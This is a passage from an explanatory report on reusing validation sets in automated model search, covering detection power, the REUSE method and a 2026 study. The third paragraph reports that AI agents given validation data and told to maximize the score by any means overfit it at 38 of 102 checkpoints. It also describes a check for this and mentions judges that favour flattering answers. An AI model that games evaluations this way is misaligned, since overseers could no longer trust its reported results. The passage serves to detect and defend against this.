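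| Stage of the search (K = 8, q = 10%) | Smallest detectable gain, n = 2,000 | Smallest detectable gain, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 2.7 points | 1.2 points |
| Round 100, after 3 replacements | 6.0 points | 2.7 points |

By round 100, the developer needs about five times as many gold checks to detect the same improvement as in round 1.

Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on classifying forest types, with 30 searches of 200 rounds at each of two set sizes. Under the other methods, up to 20.7 percent of replacements were no better than the version they replaced. REUSE produced no such replacements. But with 2,000 checks, simply keeping the best-scoring candidate led to a final improvement of 7.04 points, compared with 7.02 for REUSE, so the false improvements had little effect on the final result in this task.

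*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) also found that reusing a validation set did little harm under normal conditions. AI agents developed models for eight tasks, repeatedly scoring them on the same validation set, and the models' scores on unseen data stayed close to their validation scores. Agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best did at least as well as agents that saw the full score. A developer can therefore withhold a lot of information from a search without necessarily slowing it down.

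Access to the examples themselves was much more dangerous. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximize the score by any means, the validation score was more than 10 percent better than the result on unseen data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. To detect this, they gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the method in at most 128 tokens. This agent failed to reproduce the score at all 38 of those checkpoints, but at only six of the other 64. The check is easy to run on any safety improvement found by automated search.

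Hiding examples and limiting queries protect against overfitting to a particular set of gold checks, but not against a flaw in the gold measure itself. A judge that scores flattering answers higher will do so on sealed prompts too, so the sealed set should use a different kind of measurement where possible. If a model fails on the sealed set and the developer uses the result to change the training, the developer needs a fresh set to test the next model, because the old set has helped to shape it.
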